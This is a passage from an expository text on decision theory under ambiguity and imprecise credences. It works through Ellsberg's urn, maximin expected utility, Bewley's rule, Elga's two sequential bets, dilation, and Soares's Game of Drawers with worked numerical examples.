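The red bet has expected utility 1/3 for every $\lambda$, and the blue-or-yellow bet has 2/3. The blue bet has expected utility $\lambda$, which can be as low as 0, and the red-or-yellow bet has $1-\lambda$, which can be as low as 1/3. Maximin expected utility therefore ranks red above blue, by 1/3 to 0, and blue or yellow above red or yellow, by 2/3 to 1/3. It can produce the pattern because it evaluates each bet under a different probability function. The blue bet does worst when the urn has no blue balls, and the red-or-yellow bet does worst when all 60 non-red balls are blue.

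The set can be much smaller, since any interval for $\lambda$ that extends to both sides of 1/3 leads to the same choices. Ellsberg himself proposed giving weight $\rho$ to the expected utility under a best estimate and $1-\rho$ to the lowest expected utility. With equal estimates for the three colours, the blue bet is then worth $\rho/3$ and the red-or-yellow bet $(1+\rho)/3$, so the pattern appears whenever $\rho$ is below 1.

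The other rules don't produce the pattern as readily. Under minimax regret over the credal set, the two bets in each pair tie because the midpoint of the interval is 1/3. If the agent instead measures regret against the winning bet for each colour and averages it under each probability function, the largest regret is 2/3 for the red bet and 1/3 for the blue bet, so this version selects blue, the unknown chance. E-admissibility and maximality permit all four bets. The Hurwicz criterion produces the pattern if the weight on the lowest value is more than one half.

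### The axioms for maximin expected utility

A rule that matches some choices might still be arbitrary, so it helps to know which principles it satisfies. Gilboa and Schmeidler identified them in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (1986; journal version 1989). In their framework, an act assigns each state a lottery with known chances. An agent can mix two acts by tossing a fair or biased coin to decide which act's lottery to receive in whatever state occurs.

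Under the standard independence axiom, if you prefer $f$ to $g$, you must also prefer a mixture of $f$ and any third act $h$ to the same mixture of $g$ and $h$. Here $f$ is the red bet, $g$ is the blue bet and $h$ is a bet on yellow. A half-and-half mixture of the red and yellow bets gives a 50% chance of the prize if the ball is red or yellow, so it is the red-or-yellow bet with half the chance of being paid. Mixing the blue and yellow bets likewise gives the blue-or-yellow bet with half the chance of being paid. If you prefer red to blue, independence therefore requires you to prefer red or yellow to blue or yellow.

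Gilboa and Schmeidler object that this ignores hedging. The blue and yellow bets each have an unknown chance of winning, but the unknowns cancel when you combine the bets. Their replacement axiom, certainty independence, applies only when $h$ gives the same lottery in every state, because such an act can't hedge anything. The yellow bet is not constant across states, so the new axiom allows the pattern.

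The uncertainty aversion axiom requires that if you are indifferent between two bets $f$ and $g$, you find every mixture of them at least as good as $f$. Suppose you are indifferent between betting on blue and betting on yellow, and let $\lambda$ be the proportion of blue balls in the urn. If a fair coin decides which bet you hold, you win with probability $\frac12\lambda+\frac12(\frac23-\lambda)=\frac13$, whatever the value of $\lambda$. Under maximin expected utility with the full set of possible values of $\lambda$, each bet alone is worth 0 and the coin toss is worth 1/3. An agent with equal credences in the colours values both bets and the coin toss at 1/3, which the axiom also permits.

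The other axioms are more familiar. The agent can compare any two acts, and its preferences are transitive. Small enough changes in chances don't reverse a strict preference. An act that is at least as good in every state is at least as good overall. An agent satisfies all these conditions exactly when it ranks acts by their lowest expected utility over some closed, convex credal set, for some utility function. If the agent is not indifferent between all acts, its preferences determine the set uniquely.

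Gilboa and Schmeidler prove this by valuing each act at the utility of a constant act that the agent finds equally good. Certainty independence ensures that adding the same amount of utility in every state adds that amount to the value, and uncertainty aversion ensures that a mixture is worth at least the average of its parts. A value function with these properties is the minimum of a family of weighted averages, and since better consequences never lower the value, the weights are probabilities.

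Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem derives the credal set from preferences, as Savage's derives a credence, so the set need not contain every mix that the evidence allows. Someone with a narrow set may know something about the urn, or may know nothing and mind ambiguity only a little, and we can't tell which from their preferences alone.

### The smooth ambiguity model

In 2005 Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji proposed *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, which represents an agent's uncertainty separately from the agent's attitude to it. The agent has credences $\mu$ over the probability functions themselves, and values an act by

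$$V(a)=\sum_p \mu(p)\,\phi\big(EU_p(a)\big).$$

The function $\phi$ describes the attitude. If $\phi$ is a straight line, the formula gives the same ranking as expected utility with the average probabilities. If $\phi$ is concave, so that it rises more and more slowly, the agent dislikes having an expected utility that varies with $p$.

Suppose you think the 60 balls are equally likely to be all blue or all yellow, and $\phi(x)=\sqrt{x}$. The red bet gets $\sqrt{1/3}=0.577$. The blue bet gets the average of $\sqrt{0}$ and $\sqrt{2/3}$, or 0.408, which is as good as a known chance of about 0.17. The red-or-yellow bet gets 0.789 and the blue-or-yellow bet 0.816, so you again prefer the known chance in both comparisons. A more sharply curved $\phi$ brings the values closer to maximin.

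Choosing a single $\mu$ brings back part of the original problem, because someone who sees no basis for a credence of 1/3 in blue may also see no basis for credences over the possible mixes. Unlike in the Bayesian treatment of the machine in the previous section, the agent in this model does not average the layers of uncertainty into one number. This fits Halevy's finding that people who are averse to ambiguity usually don't reduce two-stage lotteries to single-stage ones either.

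The smooth model and maximin expected utility both fail to predict some of the choices people make. Suppose the prizes have utilities 0, ½ and 1. One act pays 1 on red, 0 on blue and ½ on yellow. Another pays 0 on red, ½ on blue and 1 on yellow. Both have expected utility $\frac23-\frac{\lambda}{2}$ for every mix, so both models predict indifference. In *Ambiguity Aversion with Three Outcomes*, Chen and Schonger report three experiments on a choice of this kind, which the economist Mark Machina proposed. Subjects preferred the act that left the chances of the two lower prizes unknown. Some people therefore care about more than the expected utility under each possible mix.

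### Bewley's rule

The economist Truman Bewley instead dropped the requirement that an agent can compare any two acts. In *Knightian decision theory. Part I* (2002, first circulated in 1986), he proposed that an agent prefers one act to another only if the first has higher expected utility under every function in the credal set. He also assumed inertia, meaning that the agent keeps the status quo unless it prefers an alternative.

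| | Red | Blue | Red or yellow | Blue or yellow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility, equal credences | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Maximin expected utility, every mix | 0.33 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Smooth model, as a known chance | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Bewley, range over every mix | 0.33 | 0 to 0.67 | 0.33 to 1 | 0.67 |

In each pair, one bet is better for some mixes and the other for the rest, so the agent prefers neither. An agent who already holds the red or the blue bet keeps it when offered the other in exchange. If the agent holds neither and must pick one, Bewley's theory doesn't determine the choice, and he accepts that Ellsberg's experiments neither confirm nor contradict the theory.

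The theory makes clearer predictions about insurance. Suppose you will lose 1 if the ball is blue, and your credal set for blue runs from 0.2 to 0.5. Without insurance your lowest expected utility is −0.5, so under maximin expected utility you would buy full cover at any price below 0.5. Under Bewley's rule you would buy only if insurance is better for every $\lambda$ in the set, so the price would have to be below 0.2. An insurer with the same credal set and no other exposure to the draw would sell only above 0.5, so you would not trade. Bewley argues that this could explain why some insurance markets don't exist. He claims only that inertia is compatible with rationality, not that rationality requires it.

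### Whether the pattern is rational

One defence of the pattern is that the evidence doesn't support a precise credence. You know only that between 0 and 60 of the balls are blue. Mark Kaplan, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, argues that an agent with a precise credence in every hypothesis is "not giving evidence its due". On this view, precise credences suit an agent with ideal evidence, such as someone who knows the bias of a coin, but even an agent with perfect powers of calculation and introspection should have a credal set for the blue balls.

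This is a good argument for having a credal set, but it doesn't yet justify preferring the known chance. Bewley's agent has a credal set and no preference in either pair, and E-admissibility allows you to bet on blue. The defender has to add that it is reasonable to give extra weight to the low end of the range. Ellsberg didn't think everyone must do so. Some of his subjects consistently chose the unknown chances, and he considered them no less reasonable than the rest.

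Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009), in *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature*, think that people are misapplying a habit from outside the laboratory, where someone who offers you a bet often knows more than you do or can influence the odds. Suppose an opponent could fill the urn after hearing your bet. If you bet on blue, the opponent would put in no blue balls, leaving you a chance of 0. If you bet on red or yellow, the opponent would put in 60 blue balls, leaving you a chance of 1/3. These are the maximin values. But in Ellsberg's problem the mix doesn't depend on your bet, and no single mix is bad for both bets.

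Al-Najjar and Weinstein cite the economist Richard Zeckhauser, who tells investors to compare their own knowledge with the other party's. A bet on unknown odds is more dangerous if the seller knows them than if nobody does. A credal set for the odds doesn't capture this difference unless the agent also represents the seller's knowledge and incentives.

They also point to Halevy's results, which would make sense if subjects who handle probabilities well can tell when the habit doesn't apply. The association is strong, but the 96% figure covers only the 16% of subjects who treated the two-stage lotteries as equivalent to simple ones. A general dislike of uncertainty in stages, as in the smooth model, could produce the same association even if subjects had no habit about opponents.

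In an early experiment, the economist William Fellner let people choose which colour would win from a deck of unknown composition, which made it hard to rig the deck against them in advance. Most still preferred a deck with guaranteed proportions. So they probably weren't acting on a considered belief that the deck was rigged, although habit could still influence people who would reject that belief if asked.

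Raiffa argued that Ellsberg's pattern of preferences is inconsistent. Suppose a fair coin decides which bet you get. Under the first plan, you get the red bet on heads and the blue-or-yellow bet on tails. Under the second, you get the blue bet on heads and the red-or-yellow bet on tails. If you follow Ellsberg's pattern, you prefer the first plan's bet whichever way the coin lands. Yet both plans give you an even chance of winning whichever ball is drawn. Maximin expected utility values both at one half, so its defenders must deny that preferring a plan's bet on each side of the coin means preferring the plan. They can appeal to hedging, because the two bets in a plan offset each other's uncertainty before the toss, and afterwards you hold only one. But you would then be indifferent between the plans before the toss and strictly prefer one bet after it, which leads to the difficulties about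 choice over time in the next case.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein call a choice rational if the person doesn't regret it after seeing an analysis of the problem. They expect people to abandon the pattern once they see where it leads. In his 2009 reply, *Two out of three ain't bad*, Siniscalchi accepts this test but not their expectation. He requires preferences to be transitive and never to favour an act that is worse in every state. If a person meets these conditions and keeps the pattern after reflection, he sees no standard by which it is irrational. On this test, whether the pattern is rational may differ from person to person, as it did for Samuelson and Savage.

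The practical disadvantage of the pattern depends on how much someone will give up for a known chance. When the prizes are equal, an agent with equal credences in the three colours loses no expected utility by following it, because the bets in each pair are equally good. If the blue prize rises to 1.6 while the red prize stays at 1, and the credal set for blue runs from 0.2 to 0.5, maximin expected utility still selects red, because the red bet is worth 0.33 and the blue bet's minimum expected utility is 0.32. With equal credences, the blue bet is worth 0.53.

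Equal credences are also easier to defend here than in most cases of ambiguity. Any reason you have to expect few blue balls is equally a reason to expect few yellow ones, so a credence of 1/3 in each is not arbitrary. The manager who hears that the raw material may have changed has no such symmetry between "changed" and "unchanged", and needs some other reason for a particular credence.

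## Two bets in sequence: imprecise credences and choice over time

*Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (Elga 2010) describes a case that lacks the symmetry that supports a precise credence for Ellsberg's urn. A stranger pulls three objects out of a bag: a regular tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. You have no statistics about such bags, so it is hard to say how confident you should be that the next object is toothpaste. Many philosophers would give a range, perhaps 0.1 to 0.8. Elga thinks this is a mistake, because no acceptable rule tells an agent with such a range how to make two simple choices in a row.

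### Why evidence might call for a range

Elga quotes several writers who think that evidence can make a precise credence unreasonable. The philosopher Isaac Levi held that an agent may decline to name a number out of "a very clear and cool judgment" that the evidence doesn't warrant one. The statistician Peter Walley thought that beliefs based on little information should be indeterminate to reflect that. The philosopher James Joyce argues that an agent with incomplete evidence should keep every probability function that the evidence doesn't exclude, instead of spreading probability evenly over the possibilities. Like Kaplan, they mean this to apply even to agents with unlimited powers of calculation.

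Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, adds a more formal argument. If you have no opinion about a quantity, you should be no more confident that it lies in one interval than in another of the same length. You should also have no opinion about its reciprocal, so the same applies to it. A single probability function can't meet both conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of ice in clouds, which scientists can describe either by how long it stays or by how fast it falls. Suppose you know only that the ice stays for between one and two hours. Treating equal intervals of time equally gives a credence of 1/2 that it stays for less than an hour and a half, but treating equal intervals of the rate (one divided by the time) equally gives 2/3. A credal set can include both of these distributions and all the others.

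A range of credences also lets you lack a preference between two options without being indifferent. With credences from 0.1 to 0.8 that the next object is toothpaste, a ticket that pays 100 if it is has an expected value between 10 and 80, and you may have no preference between the ticket and a sure 40. If you were indifferent, you would prefer a sure 41 to the ticket. With the range, you may still have no preference, because 41 is also between 10 and 80.

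### Elga's two bets

Let $H$ be any proposition, such as that it will rain tomorrow. Someone tells you that they will offer you Bet A and then, right after you accept or refuse it, Bet B. You will learn nothing about $H$ between the two offers, and you care only about money.

| | $H$ true | $H$ false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet A | −10 | 15 |
| Bet B | 15 | −10 |
| Both | 5 | 5 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

If $p$ is your credence in $H$, Bet A has expected utility $15-25p$ and Bet B has $25p-10$. With a precise credence, you should accept Bet A if $p$ is below 0.6 and Bet B if $p$ is above 0.4. Every value of $p$ meets at least one of these conditions, so you would never have to refuse both bets and give up the certain gain of 5 from accepting both.

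Now suppose your credences run from 0.1 to 0.8. Across that range, the expected utility of Bet A falls from 12.5 to −5, and that of Bet B rises from −7.5 to 10. If you apply maximin expected utility to each bet separately, you refuse both, because each has a minimum expected utility below 0, the value of refusing. E-admissibility and maximality also permit you to refuse both, because refusing Bet A is best at $p=0.8$ and refusing Bet B is best at $p=0.1$. No single credence supports both refusals, but these rules don't require the same credence to support both choices.

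Elga's main premise is that a perfectly rational agent who knows the whole set-up would accept at least one of the bets. He admits that he has no further argument for it and invites readers to imagine someone who refuses both. Levi, discussing a similar case, accepted the opposite conclusion. He saw no obligation to use the same probability function in two separate decisions.

An agent who uses minimax regret accepts both bets, because with two acts the rule amounts to maximising expected value at the midpoint of the interval. At 0.45, Bet A is worth 3.75 and Bet B is worth 1.25. Elga objects that using midpoints would commit you to valuing the toothpaste ticket at exactly 45, and evidence too thin to support a credence of exactly 0.45 seems too thin to support that price. A defender could reply that the evidence supports only the range and that the price comes from the decision rule. But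 the agent then makes each two-way choice just as someone with a credence of 0.45 would, so the width of the range does not affect the choice.

### Judging whole plans

Elga then looks for a rule that forbids refusing both bets but leaves Bet B optional when someone offers it alone. One candidate is a rule applied once, at the start, to complete plans.

| Plan | Lowest expected utility | Highest expected utility | Best when |
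|---|---|---|---|
| Accept only Bet A | −5 | 12.5 | $p$ is below 0.4 |
| Accept both | 5 | 5 | $p$ is between 0.4 and 0.6 |
| Accept only Bet B | −7.5 | 10 | $p$ is above 0.6 |
| Refuse both | 0 | 0 | never |

Maximin now selects accepting both bets. E-admissibility and maximality permit the first three plans and exclude refusing both, which has an expected utility 5 lower than accepting both under every probability function in the set.

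Suppose you planned to accept only Bet B and have just refused Bet A. You now choose between Bet B and nothing, and both permissive rules allow you to choose nothing. The rules are therefore not dynamically consistent, meaning that an agent who follows them can depart from a plan the rules permitted at the start, even though nothing unexpected has happened.

Elga considers three ways to make the agent follow the plan. In the first, the agent's credences narrow when she acts. Refusing Bet A would remove every credence below 0.6, and she would then accept Bet B. But then putting on a rain poncho instead of a suede jacket would also make her more confident that it will rain, although her choice of clothes is no evidence about the weather.

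The other two proposals leave credences alone. One requires rational agents to make plans and keep them, and the other can count a sequence of acts as irrational even if each act in it is permissible. Against both, Elga describes Sally, who cares only about money and has imprecise credences about rain. He compares two situations in which she has to decide about Bet B. In one she has already refused Bet A, and in the other nobody offered it to her. Her beliefs and the possible payoffs are the same in both, so Elga concludes that refusing Bet B must be rational in both or in neither. The situations would differ if Sally disliked breaking plans, but she doesn't. Elga thinks a bare rule against breaking plans is no more plausible than a rule against breaking mirrors.

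His argument therefore combines two claims. The first is that refusing both bets is irrational, and the second is that having refused Bet A can't affect what Sally should do about Bet B. Anyone who thinks Bet B is optional on its own has to reject one of them. Resolute choice theorists reject the second, pointing out that agents who stick to their plans often do better by their own standards than agents who reconsider at every step.

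Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, reply that Elga's assumptions about rationality are too strong, and that a rule may permit refusing both bets. A principle that judges completed sequences is little help to an agent who has already refused Bet A and must now decide on Bet B. This is a good defence of the second refusal, but a less convincing defence of refusing both bets, because the agent knew from the start that both were coming and could have secured 5 by accepting both.

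Sarah Moss compares the agent to someone in a moral dilemma, who can permissibly act on either of two conflicting considerations. On her account, an agent with imprecise credences can identify with one of the precise credences in their set when making a choice, and may later change their mind. An agent who refuses both bets then seems to have changed their mind between the two. We may criticise someone for wavering without thinking that they should never have been torn.

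The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also reports Bradley and Steele's point that Elga's reasoning would make it irrational to be unable to rank two goods. Suppose you can't rank a job as a teacher against one as a musician, even when the teaching job comes with a small bonus. You could permissibly swap the teaching job with the bonus for the music job, then swap the music job for the teaching job without the bonus, and end up worse off than you started. Few people would conclude from this that a rational person must be able to rank all careers.

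According to Sud (2014), most replies to Elga deny that the lack of a good decision rule would show that credences should be precise. A credal set might describe an agent's beliefs correctly even if they are hard to act on. Sud instead proposes new rules, as does Susanna Rinard in *A Decision Theory for Imprecise Probabilities* (2015). The Encyclopedia notes a later criticism that these rules have trouble with a version of Ellsberg's bets.

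### Counting the bets already taken

An agent using maximin expected utility can escape Elga's argument without committing to a plan, if the agent counts earlier bets and predicts later choices. If you have accepted Bet A, accepting Bet B guarantees 5, while refusing it leaves you with Bet A alone, whose lowest expected utility is −5. So you will accept Bet B. If you have refused Bet A, Bet B has a lowest expected utility of −7.5, so you will refuse it. When you decide about Bet A, you are therefore choosing between a certain 5 and 0, so you accept it.

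Chandler proves that a maximin agent accepts at least one of the bets whatever the interval. The proof requires the agent to expect to choose rationally at the second step, remember the first choice, and be certain that its credences about $H$ won't change. In *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, Elga accepts that his criticism doesn't apply to maximin. Sally's case doesn't count against maximin either, because a maximin agent treats Bet B differently only after accepting Bet A, when Bet B offsets a risk that the agent already carries.

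The same reasoning doesn't work for E-admissibility or maximality. Both rules permit either choice about Bet B whatever happened before, so an agent who follows them can't predict its own second choice. Suppose it thinks it is equally likely to accept or refuse Bet B. At $p=0.8$, accepting Bet A then gives an expected value of 5 or −5, which averages 0, while refusing Bet A gives 10 or 0, which averages 5. Refusing Bet A is therefore permissible, and so is refusing Bet B afterwards.

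In *Imprecise Probabilities and Unstable Betting Behaviour*, Mahtani (2016) doubts that the maximin reply describes people with imprecise credences. Someone with a credence of 0.1 to 0.8 in rain might pay 0.45 for a ticket worth 1 if it rains, but might just as easily refuse, perhaps depending on a coin toss or a passing mood. A maximin agent would reliably refuse to pay more than 0.1. Mahtani argues that people with imprecise credences typically can't predict their own bets, and the maximin reply requires them to. Yet sensible people wouldn't refuse both of Elga's bets, and Mahtani thinks a theory has to explain why their behaviour becomes steady in that case.

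This is a serious problem for maximin as an account of how people with imprecise credences behave. The rule can still serve as advice, because someone who adopts it can predict what they will do. But it answers Elga's argument by settling the choice about each bet, which gives up some of the freedom that made a range of credences attractive for the toothpaste bag.

Predicting one's own choices can also be harmful. *Rational decision making with imprecise probabilities* explains that agents are likely to adopt a dominated strategy if they reason backward from what they will later choose and make each later choice without regard to the branches they didn't take. A dominated strategy does worse than some available alternative whatever the state. A maximin agent that reasons this way does well with Elga's bets, but not always when it can learn something before choosing.

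### Paying not to learn

Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can free evidence be bad?*, describe two urns, X and Y, with ten marbles each. Together they hold ten black and ten white marbles, but you don't know how the colours are divided. Someone tosses a fair coin to choose an urn, then draws a marble from it. Your credence that the marble is black is exactly 1/2, because any shortage of black marbles in one urn means an equal surplus in the other.

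Now you learn that the coin selected X. That urn could hold any number of black marbles from none to ten, so your credence in black widens from 1/2 to the whole interval from 0 to 1. The same happens if you learn that the coin selected Y. This widening of a credence after new evidence is called dilation.

Suppose you can bet on black, winning 3 if the marble is black and losing 1 if it is white. Before you learn which urn it came from, the bet has expected utility 1 under every probability function in your set. Once you learn the urn, the expected utility ranges from −1 to 3 across the set, so under maximin you refuse the bet and get 0. If you foresee this, you will pay any amount below 1 to avoid learning which urn it is.

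The payment is not worth making under any member of the credal set. Let $t$ be the proportion of black marbles in X. The bet is worth $4t-1$ if the coin selected X and $3-4t$ if it selected Y. An agent who is sure that $t=0.8$ would accept the bet after learning that the coin selected X, when it is worth 2.2, and decline it after learning that the coin selected Y, when it is worth −0.2. Averaging over the two outcomes of the coin toss, the agent expects 1.1 with the information and 1 without it. The information is worth nothing at $t=0.5$ and does not have negative expected value at any $t$, which is true of all free information for an agent with a precise credence.

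Paying 0.5 to stay ignorant and then betting is also a dominated strategy, because it leaves you with 2.5 or −1.5, while learning the urn and betting anyway would leave you with 3 or −1. Judged in advance, the plan to bet whichever urn you learn of has expected utility 1 for every $t$, and maximin would select it. But once you know the urn, the maximin choice is not to bet, so you can't rely on yourself to carry out the plan. The infra-Bayesian update rule, which appears in the bandit case, removes this conflict.

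Under maximality, betting and declining are both permissible once you know the urn. Bradley and Steele prove that this rule never requires an agent to pay to avoid free evidence, although it may permit it. They also cite earlier results that no other rule for imprecise credences does better on this point. The two examples therefore favour different rules. Elga's bets are a problem for maximality, but not for a far-sighted maximin agent, because maximality permits an agent to refuse both bets and forgo a sure gain of 5. The urns are a worse problem for maximin, because it requires the agent to pay to avoid free evidence, whereas maximality never requires an agent to refuse both of Elga's bets.

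The philosopher Roger White objects to dilation itself, because you know in advance that your credence in black will be the whole interval whichever urn you learn about. So it seems you should adopt that interval now, even though you know that exactly half of all the marbles are black. The usual reply is that the interval leaves out important information about the set of credence functions. A function that is sure of $t=0.8$ moves to 0.8 on learning X and to 0.2 on learning Y, and these average to 1/2. Other functions move in the opposite direction. Learning X and learning Y produce the same interval, but the functions are arranged differently within it.

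Eva and Stern's *Comparative Opinion Loss* shows that agents can also lose opinions by learning when they have no numerical credences and only judge some propositions to be at least as likely as others. This can happen if they can suspend judgement about such comparisons. Dilation therefore doesn't arise only because credal sets use numbers, though an agent with a single precise credence avoids it.

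### Sets too wide to learn

Dilation widens a range of credences, and some ranges never narrow. Suppose there are two hypotheses and your initial credence in the first is the whole range from 0 to 1. Bayes's rule multiplies the odds on a hypothesis by a number that measures how strongly the evidence favours it. Your starting odds take every value from zero upwards, and they still do after you multiply them all by 3, or by a million, so your credence is still the whole range.

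The factory manager who suspects that the raw material has changed could face this problem. As before, a test run has about a 0.97 chance of success if the material hasn't changed and 0.5 if it has.

| Credence in change before a test run | After a success | After a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.11 | 0.81 |
| 0.1 to 0.4 | 0.05 to 0.26 | 0.65 to 0.92 |
| 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |

With enough informative tests, every starting credence strictly between 0 and 1 would approach the truth. But after any given number of tests, the set still contains some credences that started so close to 0 or 1 that they have hardly moved. Walley regarded this as an unsurprising consequence of starting with no opinion. He thought agents should use a set that is nearly as wide but still changes with the evidence.

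His imprecise Dirichlet model is a set of this kind. For a machine that either fails or runs, it contains every Beta$(a,b)$ distribution over the failure rate for which $a$ and $b$, the imagined earlier failures and successes, are positive and add up to a fixed number $s$. After $k$ failures in $n$ runs, the credence in another failure ranges between

$$\frac{k}{n+s}\quad\text{and}\quad\frac{k+s}{n+s}.$$

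With $s=2$, the range is 0 to 1 before any runs. A failure on the first run narrows it to between 1/3 and 1. After 2 failures in 100 runs, it is 0.020 to 0.039, with the uniform prior's estimate of 0.029 in the middle. The whole range is below the repair threshold of 0.1, so the manager should run the machine under every rule.

Data can narrow the model's range because each of its priors has the weight of only two runs. The set of all Beta distributions includes some with the weight of a million runs, which 100 real runs would barely change. Someone still has to choose this weight, $s$. With $s=100$, which includes Beta(50,50), the range after the same 100 runs would be 0.01 to 0.51, and the rules would lead to different choices about the repair.

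The model also assumes that the runs are exchangeable, so its narrow range applies to the next run only if conditions stay the same. If the manager's credence in a change is between 0.1 and 0.4, and the credence in failure after a change is 0.5, the overall credence in failure ranges from 0.07 to 0.22, which includes values above and below 0.1. Maximin and minimax regret select the repair, while E-admissibility and maximality permit either act.

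### When almost anything is permissible

Critics of the permissive rules say that this happens far too often, and that in many important choices the rules would permit almost anything. People who debate the long-run effects of charity have pressed the point. Suppose a donation does 10 units of good now. Over the following centuries it also affects population, economic growth and the climate, and the total of these effects is either a gain of 1,000 or a loss of 1,000. If $q$ is your credence that the long-run effects are good, the expected value of donating compared with not donating is

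$$10+1000q-1000(1-q)=2000q-990,$$

which is positive only if $q$ is above 0.495. With credences from 0.4 to 0.6, it runs from −190 to 210, and both acts are permissible. Even a range of 0.49 to 0.51 doesn't settle the matter. If the same is true of every charity, someone who wants to do the most good for everyone, including future people, seems to have no reason to prefer any act to any other.

In a July 2026 Effective Altruism Forum post that links to Elga's paper and shares its title, *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, Vasco Grilo dismisses an argument for this conclusion because it relies on imprecise credences. A precise credence does settle whether each donor should give, but Elga's thesis is compatible with several precise credences being rational on the same evidence. If the evidence permits credences of both 0.49 and 0.50, a reasonable person could still either give or not,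 because a donor should give at 0.50 but not at 0.49.

A symmetry argument would help more, because it could support a credence of exactly 0.5, and the 10 units of immediate good would then determine the choice. It works well for effects that nobody can foresee, such as how a donation changes which people happen to meet. It works less well when there are specific reasons on each side, for example if faster growth reduces poverty but raises emissions. Such reasons aren't symmetric in the way that blue and yellow are in Ellsberg's urn.

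Stricter rules would also settle the choice, but they give different answers. With credences from 0.4 to 0.6, maximin rules out the donation because its lowest expected value is −190, whereas not donating has a certain value of 0 in this example. Minimax regret selects the donation because its largest regret is 190, compared with 210 for not donating. Neither rule uses more evidence about the long-run effects than maximality does.

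Maximality still excludes some acts. If a second charity has the same long-run effects as the first but does 12 units of good now, it is better by 2 under every function in the set, so giving to the first is impermissible. This requires the donor to believe the long-run effects are the same. That is plausible for two organisations that deliver the same vaccine in the same region, but much less so for a vaccine programme and a climate campaign.

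Seamus Bradley accepts much of the remaining permissiveness. In *Scientific Uncertainty and Decision Making*, he argues that when uncertainty is severe, rationality may only be able to rule out some options, and that optimising with probabilities that may be faulty does not guarantee success. On this view, the donor makes no mistake by having no preference between the vaccine programme and the climate campaign, and may choose on other grounds, such as an earlier promise to one of them.

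## The Game of Drawers: does maximin expected utility make an agent cautious?

Maximin expected utility is appealing partly because it seems cautious. In the charity example, it ruled out the donation because harm might follow. The AI researcher Nate Soares argues in *Knightian uncertainty* that an agent using this rule is cautious about only some of its uncertainty. His main example is a game in which the agent picks a 99% chance of losing $1,000.

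### The game

You face one of two boxes, and you don't know which. Each has a drawer A and a drawer B, and you must choose a drawer.

| | Box 1 | Box 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Drawer A | 99%: lose 1,000; 1%: gain 99,300 | 99%: lose 1,000; 1%: gain 99,500 |
| Expected value of A | 3 | 5 |
| Drawer B | gain 2 | gain 10 |

Suppose for now that utility equals money, and let $q$ be the probability that you face Box 2. Drawer A is then worth $3+2q$ and drawer B $2+8q$. If you know the chances inside the drawers but nothing about which box you face, your credal set contains every $q$ from 0 to 1. Both drawers do worst at $q=0$, where A is worth 3 and B is worth 2, so maximin selects A.

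Soares expects most people to choose B. An agent with equal credences in the two boxes would also choose B, because it values A at 4 and B at 6. Minimax regret selects B too, because B falls short of A by at most 1, while A can fall short of B by 5. A has the higher expected value only if $q$ is below 1/6.

The maximin agent assumes the worst about which box it faces, but it averages over the gamble inside the drawer as any expected utility maximiser would. It is therefore cautious about the box, which changes a drawer's value by at most 8 dollars, but accepts a gamble that will probably lose it 1,000 dollars. An expected utility maximiser who is confident of facing Box 1 takes the same gamble, so the game doesn't show that maximin is generally the more reckless rule. But maximin is the wrong rule for someone who adopts it to avoid such gambles.

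### Which uncertainties count as ambiguous

The agent's choice depends on where it draws the line between ambiguity and ordinary risk.

| What the agent treats as ambiguous | Lowest expected value of A | Lowest expected value of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (each box has probability 1/2) | 4 | 6 | B |
| The box | 3 | 2 | A |
| The gamble (each box has probability 1/2) | −1,000 | 6 | B |
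| The box and the gamble | −1,000 | 2 | B |

The last two rows allow the gamble any chance of winning from 0 to 1, but a far smaller range also changes the agent's choice. If the box is ambiguous and the chance of winning might be 0.999% instead of 1%, drawer A is worth slightly less than 2 dollars in Box 1, and the agent switches to B.

Soares objects that both kinds of uncertainty are gaps in the agent's knowledge, and that treating one of them differently means mistaking it for a feature of the world. A defender can answer that the distinction reflects the agent's evidence. In Ellsberg's urn, you know how many balls are red but not how many are blue. The distinction works well when someone has stated the chances, but that is rare outside a laboratory. The factory manager who has seen two failures in 100 runs could treat the old failure rate as known or give it a range, and under maximin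 that choice can change whether the manager should repair the machine. An expected utility maximiser also has to judge how reliable the record is, but it averages over all the uncertainty, so its decision doesn't depend on how the uncertainty is classified.

Treating everything as ambiguous doesn't help either. Soares points out that almost any act has some remote chance of ending in disaster, for example because our physics is badly wrong. If the credal set includes distributions that give such disasters a probability of 1, almost every act has a terrible minimum expected utility and the rule gives little guidance.

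### The finished tennis match

Soares also imagines a tennis match between Anabel and Zara that has already taken place. A friend you trust completely has given you a complicated logical sentence that is true if and only if Anabel won, but you haven't yet worked out whether it is true. You could say your credence that Anabel won should be either 0 or 1, though you don't know which, so your credal set is {0, 1}.

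A bookmaker now offers odds of a billion to one on the player of your choice. If you stake 1 dollar on Anabel and your credence that she wins is 0, you expect to lose that dollar, however large the prize. If your credence that she wins is 1, you expect to lose a dollar staked on Zara. Under maximin you refuse both bets, although someone with a credence of one half would expect to gain about 500 million dollars from either.

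A defender of the rule should reject this credal set. The same reasoning would give {0, 1} for every settled question, such as whether a coin under a cup has landed heads, because the answer is already either true or false. A credal set should represent what the evidence supports, and here the evidence doesn't favour either player. This reply reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. If you know that one player wins 99% of their matches but don't know which player it is, a set running from 0.01 to 0.99 seems reasonable, and with it you would refuse any odds below 99 to 1.

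The agent could do better by tossing a fair coin to choose which player to bet on. At a billion to one, the expected gain is about 500 million dollars whoever won, so maximin prefers this to refusing. But as with Raiffa's plans for Ellsberg's urn, the advantage disappears after the toss, and the agent then refuses the bet unless it committed itself to betting beforehand.

### Caution in the utilities

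Soares thinks caution belongs in the utilities, where an expected utility maximiser can already express it. Suppose someone is about to roll a thousand-sided die. You can take 100 dollars whatever happens, or agree to pay 898 if the die shows a 1 and receive 101 otherwise. The second option has an expected value of 100.001 dollars, a tenth of a cent more than the first, but Soares would take the sure 100 because losing 898 dollars would hurt more than the extra dollar would help.

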